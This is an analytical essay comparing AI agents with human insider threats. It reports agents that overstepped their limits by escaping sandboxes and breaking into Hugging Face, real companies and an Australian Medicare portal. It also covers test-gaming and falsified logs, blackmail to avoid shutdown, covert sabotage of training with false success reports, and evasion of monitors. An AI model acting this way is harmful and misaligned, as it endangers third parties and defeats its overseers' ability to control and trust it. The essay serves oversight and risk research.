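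Anthropic also combines the two approaches. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the security of weights, sandboxes and the review of code changes as well as the monitoring of internal use. On the company's most-used platform, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocks one in 47,000 decisions and must have blocked more than 21,000 in August. The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything forbidden or that the monitor misses a good deal.

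A separate system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This is insider security in Shlegeris's sense, except that software does nearly all the reviewing. With 30,000 agents at work, people probably couldn't do much more of it themselves.

The monitoring has also had gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". The August report also covers a model reserved for internal use that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. One unmonitored agent with access to something valuable could matter more than thousands of monitored agents that fix bugs, so a platform-wide average is a poor measure of the danger.

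Outsiders have had little chance to look for such exceptions. When METR's staff assessed part of the August report, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to an employee's, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary). These evaluators could compare agents' permissions with those their tasks require, and ask who approved any extra permissions.

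## What AI agents have done with the access they had

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The most serious incidents happened while the agents were being tested. Developers test a model's abilities before deciding how to release it, and a cybersecurity test usually instructs the agent to break into something. Developers may also switch off safeguards that customers' versions have, so that they can measure the model's full ability. Agents doing company work, such as repairing code, are much more like employees than agents in these tests are, and their publicly reported misconduct is milder.

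The victims also differed from those in most of the human cases. Leeson, Kerviel and Childs harmed the organisations that had trusted them. The agents were insiders at their developers, but the systems they entered belonged to other companies and a government agency. The closest human parallel is an employee who uses the office network to break into another firm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

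The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service. On 8 July some of them exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for its live service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

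OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

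Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

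Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, as Leeson and Kerviel had. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts, the kind of separation Barings lacked.

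The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts, so many that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, so the account of the earlier warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

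### The warnings at OpenAI

In May, agents in other experiments began leaving each other notes in the package service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue.

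The package service failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and soon found another flaw to exploit.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the people in charge of incident response did not realize that agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered. OpenAI's staff repaired the package service but restarted tests that gave the agents a reason to look for another way out. Similarly, several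 people at Société Générale each saw part of the problem and closed their own query once the immediate discrepancy had gone.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement about an attack it already understood. OpenAI also now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nobody at the two banks had such a duty. The new rule may matter more than the expanded monitoring, because the alert of 27 June did reach people who could have stopped the test.

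### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

On 19 July a monitor alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list because it knew its attacker had them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation.

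OpenAI therefore made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face announced it. As in the cases of Kerviel and Ames, the decisive evidence came from records that the insider could not change. In this case the records belonged to another company, so OpenAI might have taken much longer if that company had not noticed the break-in.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests after the alert, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they did not know why so many ended then. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face.

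The activity that set off the alert was closer to ordinary insider harm, because the victim was OpenAI. On 19 July agents gained full administrative control of a cluster in the research environment and obtained credentials connected to the system that stores OpenAI's secrets. They also opened a route that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind, so the danger had continued after the earlier runs ended. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the whole cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

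### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

The agents' task was to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were connected. The models had their usual safety training. They ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public versions. Three models were involved:

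- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. In four runs it broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the company was real, and continued in all four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for programs in the Python language. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
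- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, so at least one went undetected for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's own security system had removed the malicious package, but nobody had stopped Opus 4.7. After breaking in, the third model showed restraint that protected its victim from further harm, much as Childs's restraint had protected San Francisco.

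Anthropic's review provides something that most accounts of insiders lack, a count of the cases in which nothing happened:

141,006 runs ÷ 6 break-ins ≈ one break-in per 23,500 runs.

This figure is not an estimate of how often an agent doing company work would misuse its access. Every agent in the sample had instructions to break into something, and most never came across a real company they could mistake for the target. The figure is also accurate only if the review found every break-in.

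Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had a false belief about where they were. That reasonably describes a model that stopped once it realised its mistake, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in the other two it continued without that justification. Anthropic also criticises Mythos 5, which tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open the accounts it needed.

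### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered an Australian government website was researching public spending on medicines at OpenAI's request and had no instructions to attack anything. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, this was also an internal test of the model's abilities, and the agent lacked some of the safeguards that public models have. But the task could have come from any office, so the incident is more informative about ordinary work than a hacking test would be.

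On 18 June, American time, the agent used a public website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme. The site blocked some of the information it requested, and the agent got around the block. It had no login or other special access. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or kept any access.

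Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect "relatively minor", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. He also said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites had been normal. But a later Information Age timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

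The Australian government did not notice the intrusion, and nobody intervened while it was happening. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later, during the review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took about another month to tell the government. It e-mailed a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, and staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, first looked at the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the e-mail was sent.

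The government usually gives the whole delay as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That count combines the American date of the intrusion with the Australian date of the e-mail, and in a single time zone the delay is 83 days. More than a third of it came after OpenAI knew. When the victim is an outsider, time to detection therefore leaves out the time taken to tell the victim, and Services Australia could not repair its server until somebody told it about the flaw.

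Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time, and said investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

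On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese promised compulsory reporting of such incidents and a regulator that could impose large penalties, in legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review, however, recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings.

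### Agents doing company work

Agents doing company work have overstepped in smaller ways. A long-running OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, before OpenAI paused its use. Another agent explored OpenAI's cluster but reached only its own user's machines.

A post on a public site can still do serious harm, because deleting it does not delete other people's copies. In this respect the GitHub incident was more like a leak than a break-in, and the harm depended on what the model posted.

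According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases of misconduct by leading developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that went against what users wanted. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not an isolated event. But the count combines trivial and serious incidents, and nobody has published how many tasks they came from. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

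Some evidence suggests that the milder record of working agents reflects how they actually behave. Before July, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding and less in research tests, so it was more likely to notice misconduct by a coding agent. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents have, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the result. If it holds, ordinary safeguards make a great difference, although a company with tens of thousands of agents at work could still have a few that try to attack infrastructure.

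### The incidents beside the human cases

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | Public GitHub post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's situation | Hacking test, safeguards reduced | Hacking test, filters and monitoring off | Research test, safeguards reduced | Company work |
| Access held | Sandbox and package service | Test machine, connected to the internet by mistake | Public internet | Sandbox |
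| What it reached | Live systems, credentials, private code | Three organisations' systems | Internal files, no patient records | A public website |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days | Almost 3 months or longer for the earliest | 54 days | |
| What ended it | Many runs ended | Runs ended; one model stopped itself; PyPI removed the package | Nobody intervened | OpenAI paused use of the model |

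None of these incidents did nearly as much harm as the best-known human insiders. Nobody died and no company collapsed as a result. The damage at Hugging Face can't be compared directly with Kerviel's €4.9 billion loss, because OpenAI and METR describe it in terms of machines, credentials and files instead of money.

The cost of cleaning up is easier to compare. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their inquiry alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them free. San Francisco spent slightly less trying to regain control during Childs's lockout. OpenAI also had to rebuild a cluster, a database and storage systems, and it hired outside security specialists. Most organisations in Keeney and colleagues' study of insider sabotage lost $20,000 or less, so the attack must have cost far more than a typical case. As in San Francisco, much of the expense came from finding out what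 the intruder might have left behind.

The agents were also active for much less time than the human insiders. Ames had almost nine years and Leeson about two and a half, but the agents inside Hugging Face had about three days. Late discovery did less harm than at the CIA because a test agent normally loses its access when its run ends, even if nobody has noticed what it did. An agent that a company keeps in the same job for months would not have this limit.

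### Small harm or good luck

Some of the people closest to the incidents regard the agents as fairly restrained. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The developers found no attempt to destroy data or make money from it. They had also removed safeguards that, by their own accounts, would have blocked or flagged most of the dangerous actions. On this view, the incidents were testing accidents, and better test environments should prevent most of them.

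But the agents had enough access to do much worse. At Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access and live credentials, and could change private code. Inside OpenAI, one agent replaced a trusted piece of test software with its own version where other jobs would fetch it. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had run the replacement.

The harm was small for a different reason in each case. The Medicare site held aggregate statistics and was separate from patients' records, so the agent could do little damage there whatever it was trying to do. The agents at Hugging Face had extensive access, and the harm stayed small mainly because destroying data would not have helped them pass their test. As with Childs, the defenders could not have counted on this.

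The package that Mythos 5 published is a clearer example of luck. Its code ran on the 15 systems that happened to install it before PyPI removed it, and the model had not chosen any of them. One was a scanner that a security company used to look for malicious packages, and even there the code extracted the company's credentials.

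## Motive, deterrence and vetting

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage there, mainly because damage would not have helped them pass their test. An insider's aims can therefore limit harm as much as a safeguard does, and employers try to influence those aims. They check people's debts and loyalties before granting access, and anyone who misuses that access risks dismissal or prison. An AI agent has no debts and cannot go to prison, so it is unclear which of these methods would work on it.

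### Why people misuse their access

Counterintelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as MICE, short for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. For insiders in general, who include traders and engineers, a better list is money, grievance, conviction and the need to hide an earlier mistake.

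Money is the most common motive among American spies, but Herbig found that its share fell from 45 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s to 28 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. In the later group, 68 per cent received no payment, so a search for unexplained cash, which exposed Ames, would have missed most of them. Divided loyalties, a form of conviction, came second at 22 per cent. Grievance can lead to sabotage, as it did at the defence manufacturer whose dismissed administrator had planted a program to delete its software.

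Unlike the other motives, the need to hide a mistake tends to grow. Leeson made false entries to hide losses, and every new loss gave him more to hide. People can also start with one motive and continue with another, as Ames did after first selling secrets because he was in debt.

### How dismissal and prison deter people

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise the economist Gary Becker's classic account of deterrence. People obey a rule when they expect the penalty to cost them more than they would gain by breaking it:

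chance of getting caught × penalty > gain

Suppose an employee could steal $10,000, and getting caught would cost $500,000 in lost earnings and fines. The expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of getting caught is above 2 per cent, so even weak supervision should deter someone who reasons this way. Most people also have better reasons not to steal, so the rarity of spying among people with security clearances doesn't show how much the threat of prison deters them.

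The formula helps explain where deterrence failed. By the end of 1994, Leeson already faced ruin if anyone found his losses. Another bad trade would hardly have increased his punishment, and a very good one might have saved him. Lubitz did not intend to survive, and Snowden left the country before the first article appeared. Childs withheld the passwords even after a police inspector warned him that refusing could be a crime. He later argued that he was entitled to refuse, and a penalty has less effect on someone who thinks it does not apply to him.

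### The blackmail experiment of 2025

The best-known evidence that AI models might act on something like a motive comes from an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's e-mail account. Claude learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*).

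Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, in similar scenarios. Most showed some tendency to blackmail. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that every model misbehaved in some way and that some let a fictional executive die. The models had harmless goals, such as serving American interests. Either a conflict between the goal and the company's new direction or a threat of replacement was enough to provoke misconduct. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved properly. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but did not end it.

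The blackmail experiment was a stress test that left the models without an ethical way to reach their goals. It also put the affair in plain view, and DLA Piper notes that a model may use a provocative detail just because it is there. The results therefore do not show how often an agent would blackmail someone in a real workplace.

Replacement is the closest thing an AI model has to dismissal. Fear of dismissal normally restrains employees, but in the experiment the threat of replacement triggered the misconduct. This may be partly because employers threaten dismissal as the consequence of an offence, whereas Kyle had already decided to shut the model down, so good behaviour would not have prevented it. People can also be dangerous when dismissal no longer threatens them, and most of the saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied had already left their employers.

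Anthropic later blamed a gap in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which included science fiction about disobedient AI. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This fits their explanation, because the safety training had taught good conduct to a character called Claude.

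Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Anthropic has used such methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on these tests, so the 2025 results are out of date for Claude.

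### Conviction and concealment in newer models

Newer models still misbehave in other simulated workplaces. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a fictional research project at an AI company. The team was about to train some internal patterns out of a model. In the chat history it could read, the agent had already objected that the model would lose the ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled it.

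In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly supplied a file of zeros in place of the data the training needed. The training finished normally but removed nothing, and the agent reported success. It admitted the swap only when the project leader asked direct questions about the run.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. An employer would object to both open and secret interference, but a team can undo interference it knows about.

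The closest human motive is conviction, and a second experiment by Lynch and colleagues supports this comparison. Models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases when the instructions said the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, compared with 16.7 per cent when the instructions reversed the effect of the labels. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequence.

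This does not prove that models hold convictions as people do. The scenario supplied the agent's earlier objection, and the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Lynch and colleagues also searched for situations that produced misconduct and adapted them to particular models, so their rates cannot be used to rank developers. But whatever caused the wrong labels, a company that relied on them would have trained its next model on wrong data.

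Agents also sometimes hide earlier misconduct. In a simulated cybersecurity job, Gemini introduced unauthorised security procedures and forged a manager's approval. It learned that unauthorised changes could cost it some of its access only after making them, too late for the penalty to deter it. It then deleted files to cover up what it had done, much as Kerviel kept entering false trades for fear of discovery.

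Evidence from real work is milder. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 records of coding sessions for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks complete and concealing errors. Severe cases occurred in 1.8 per cent of sessions.

### Rewards, fines and a way out

Bribery may work less well on agents than on people. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had agents act as auditors estimating a figure in a company's accounts. Someone then told the agent, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Agents often gave way to their superior, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but seldom to the client's finance chief.

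Wang then added a career reward, such as a job with the client. The agents changed their estimates less than before and described the offer as a threat to their independence. Wang argues that an agent has nothing to gain or lose. The agents may also have recognised the offer as a standard example from professional ethics. If so, a less obvious inducement might work better.

Fines produced more varied results. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save by breaking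 the rule.

Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4, while five other models still obeyed every time. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 per cent when the instructions described a likely audit and a larger fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare these results with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to be late because they treated the fine as a price.

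Some agents therefore calculate as Becker described, but the company would have paid these fines. The experiment shows that these agents weigh their employer's costs, but not that they fear any consequences for themselves. Each condition had only 25 runs, and most of the models were open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the most capable models of 2026.

In other experiments, agents responded to punishment differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens and can sometimes punish each other. When punishment was possible, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while agents contributed slightly less. But in *Law in Silico* (2025), models simulating members of a society committed fewer crimes when the stated punishment was harsher. Models may be able to imitate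 people who fear punishment without responding to it the same way when they play for themselves, but the two settings differ too much to tell.

Giving an agent an acceptable way to object looks more promising than threatening it. Francesca Gomez tested this in a 2025 study that applied methods from human insider-risk work to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Across several models, blackmail was much less common when the agent could raise the problem through a channel that guaranteed a pause and independent review.

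Lynch and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let models decline to label a transcript. The share of wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave wrong labels in 26.7 per cent of cases, so some models did not always use the option to decline.

### Over-eager agents

A common objection to the insider comparison is that most misbehaving agents are pursuing an assigned task too hard, not being disloyal. Axios reported that Google DeepMind's review of its own coding agents mostly found over-eagerness or misunderstandings. *Gram* (2026), another Google DeepMind study, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, and "overeagerness" explained many of these cases.

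The purchasing experiment also supports the objection. Under a neutrally worded rule with a small and unlikely fine, compliance fell to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. An assistant that breaks the law to deliver toner on time is trying to help its user, and a company would not normally call an employee who did the same a spy.

Over-eager agents still count as an insider risk, because the official US definition that Pistillo and colleagues use includes unintended harm. A hospital loses the same records whether an agent destroys them on purpose or because it misunderstood an instruction to tidy up.

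The cause matters more when a company chooses safeguards. An over-eager agent may have no reason to hide what it does. In 96 per cent of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the rule it broke, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem by reading the answer. Clearer instructions can also help. An order to obey the law whatever the user asked raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance by an average of 76 percentage points across a range of pressure tactics, but raised GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7.

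An over-eager agent can still weaken oversight. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9 per cent of sessions from a public collection. An agent might do this just to finish a job faster, but the weaker check would also miss a deliberate saboteur.

### Vetting people and testing models

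Employers vet people by checking their past, speaking to references and sometimes using lie detectors. These methods are weak even with humans, as Ames showed by passing two lie-detector tests. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that security staff struggle to find valid warning signs in people. It predicts that AI insiders will be even harder to find because they will be better at learning to avoid detection.

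Unlike an employer vetting a job candidate, a developer can present a model with the same temptation thousands of times before granting it any access, changing one detail at a time to see what affects its behavior. Graves points out that developers can also pause a model, copy it and examine its internal activity.

Simple statistics show how much repeated tests can establish. If a model passes *n* independent tests without misbehaving, its true rate of misconduct in such situations is probably below a limit of about

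3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence.

After 20 clean runs, the rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as roughly 15 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Even 3,000 runs may be too few for a large developer. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If one in a million were harmful, that would mean about 1,000 harmful decisions in a month, and ruling out such a rate would take about 3 million clean tests.

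The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so there is little sign that suspecting a test made it behave better. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and, according to Graves, found signs that both suspected a test more often than their written answers showed.

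A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent, according to Lynch and colleagues. That is still low, but anyone relying on the ordinary test would have thought the problem was gone.

A good test score is also less informative when the developer has trained the model on similar situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, which brought its misbehavior score close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training put more emphasis on the reasons for good conduct.

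Like AI models, people recognise tests, and everyone knows when they are taking a lie-detector test. But employers can also draw on years of an employee's conduct, including times when the employee did not expect anyone to check. A model can build a similar record at work, though much of it loses its value when a new version replaces the model. Graves therefore recommends checking models again after deployment, especially when their training or duties change.

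When developers run large numbers of tests, people cannot read all the transcripts, so other models have to grade them. The labelling experiment shows how this grading could fail. A grader might share the objection that led an agent to sabotage its work, and pass the agent for that reason. Developers could compare grades from different companies' models and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

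### Whether the risks are "functionally indistinguishable"

Pistillo and colleagues are right that a model can do the same damage to an organisation as a person can, but the phrase "functionally indistinguishable" is misleading as a description of how to prevent that damage. The memo lists measures that the US government uses for people, such as common guidelines for granting clearances, continuous vetting and efforts to reach someone who seems to be heading towards a damaging act. None of the safeguards it proposes for models requires the model to fear punishment.

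The memo also argues that models may pose a higher risk than people for as long as existing insider-risk programmes do not cover them. If so, its own argument implies that the two risks are not equal today. Extending those programmes to models would close a legal gap, but some procedures designed for people, such as asking about debts and threatening dismissal, would not suit a model.

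## Copies, speed and the need for outside help

An employer hires, vets and dismisses people one at a time, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of agents on one model and start or stop them in seconds. Even if agents' aims were no worse than employees', these differences would change how well ordinary safeguards work. Some make an agent more dangerous than a person with the same access, and others make it less dangerous.

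### When the checker is a copy of the actor

Segregation of duties assumes that the person who acts and the person who checks have different interests. An accountant normally gains nothing from a trader's hidden position and could lose their career by covering it up.

Kerviel's trading assistant, who was supposed to be independent of him, may have been an exception. He recorded seven provisions of more than €50 million each for Kerviel, although such corrections rarely exceeded a few hundred thousand euros. One, for €1.5 billion, concealed the previous year's secret gains. Société Générale's inspectors found that when the middle office asked the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he repeated Kerviel's explanation unchanged.

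A dishonest trader has to find an accomplice and trust him, but when one copy of a model reviews code written by another, the two may fail together without any agreement.

Suppose that an agent misbehaves on a task with probability *p* = 0.01, and that the agent checking it fails with the same probability. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far the failures coincide, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always happen together. For two agents with the same failure rate,

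probability that both fail = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives

0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.005,

or about fifty times the figure for independent failures. In a million tasks, some 5,000 failures would get past the checker instead of 100. Once the first agent has misbehaved, the chance that the checker fails too is about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

These numbers are invented. A developer could measure the real correlation by giving both agents thousands of tasks with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same ones. To learn about deliberate misconduct, it would also need to plant sabotage in some of the work and see whether the checker reported it.

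### How often models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an experiment close to the first of these tests. One agent handed its work to another, and an ordinary program scored whether each had kept to its rules. When both agents were copies of a small model from Mistral, the correlation between their results was 0.916, and both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. With a correlation that high, the checker in the invented example would catch less than a tenth of the misconduct.

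Some of this correlation may have come from the handoff, because a poor result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. The correlation was weaker when one of the agents used a different model, but using a model from a different company made no clear further difference. The experiment can't show whether the correlation fell because the replacement model was different or because it was less capable, since at least one replacement was also a weaker model.

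People make the same mistakes as each other too. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. When 48 programs were tested on a million inputs, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The most common fault was drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

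Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program had caused more than half of the original failures, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Additional checkers are therefore much better at catching a fault unique to one agent than a fault that most agents share.

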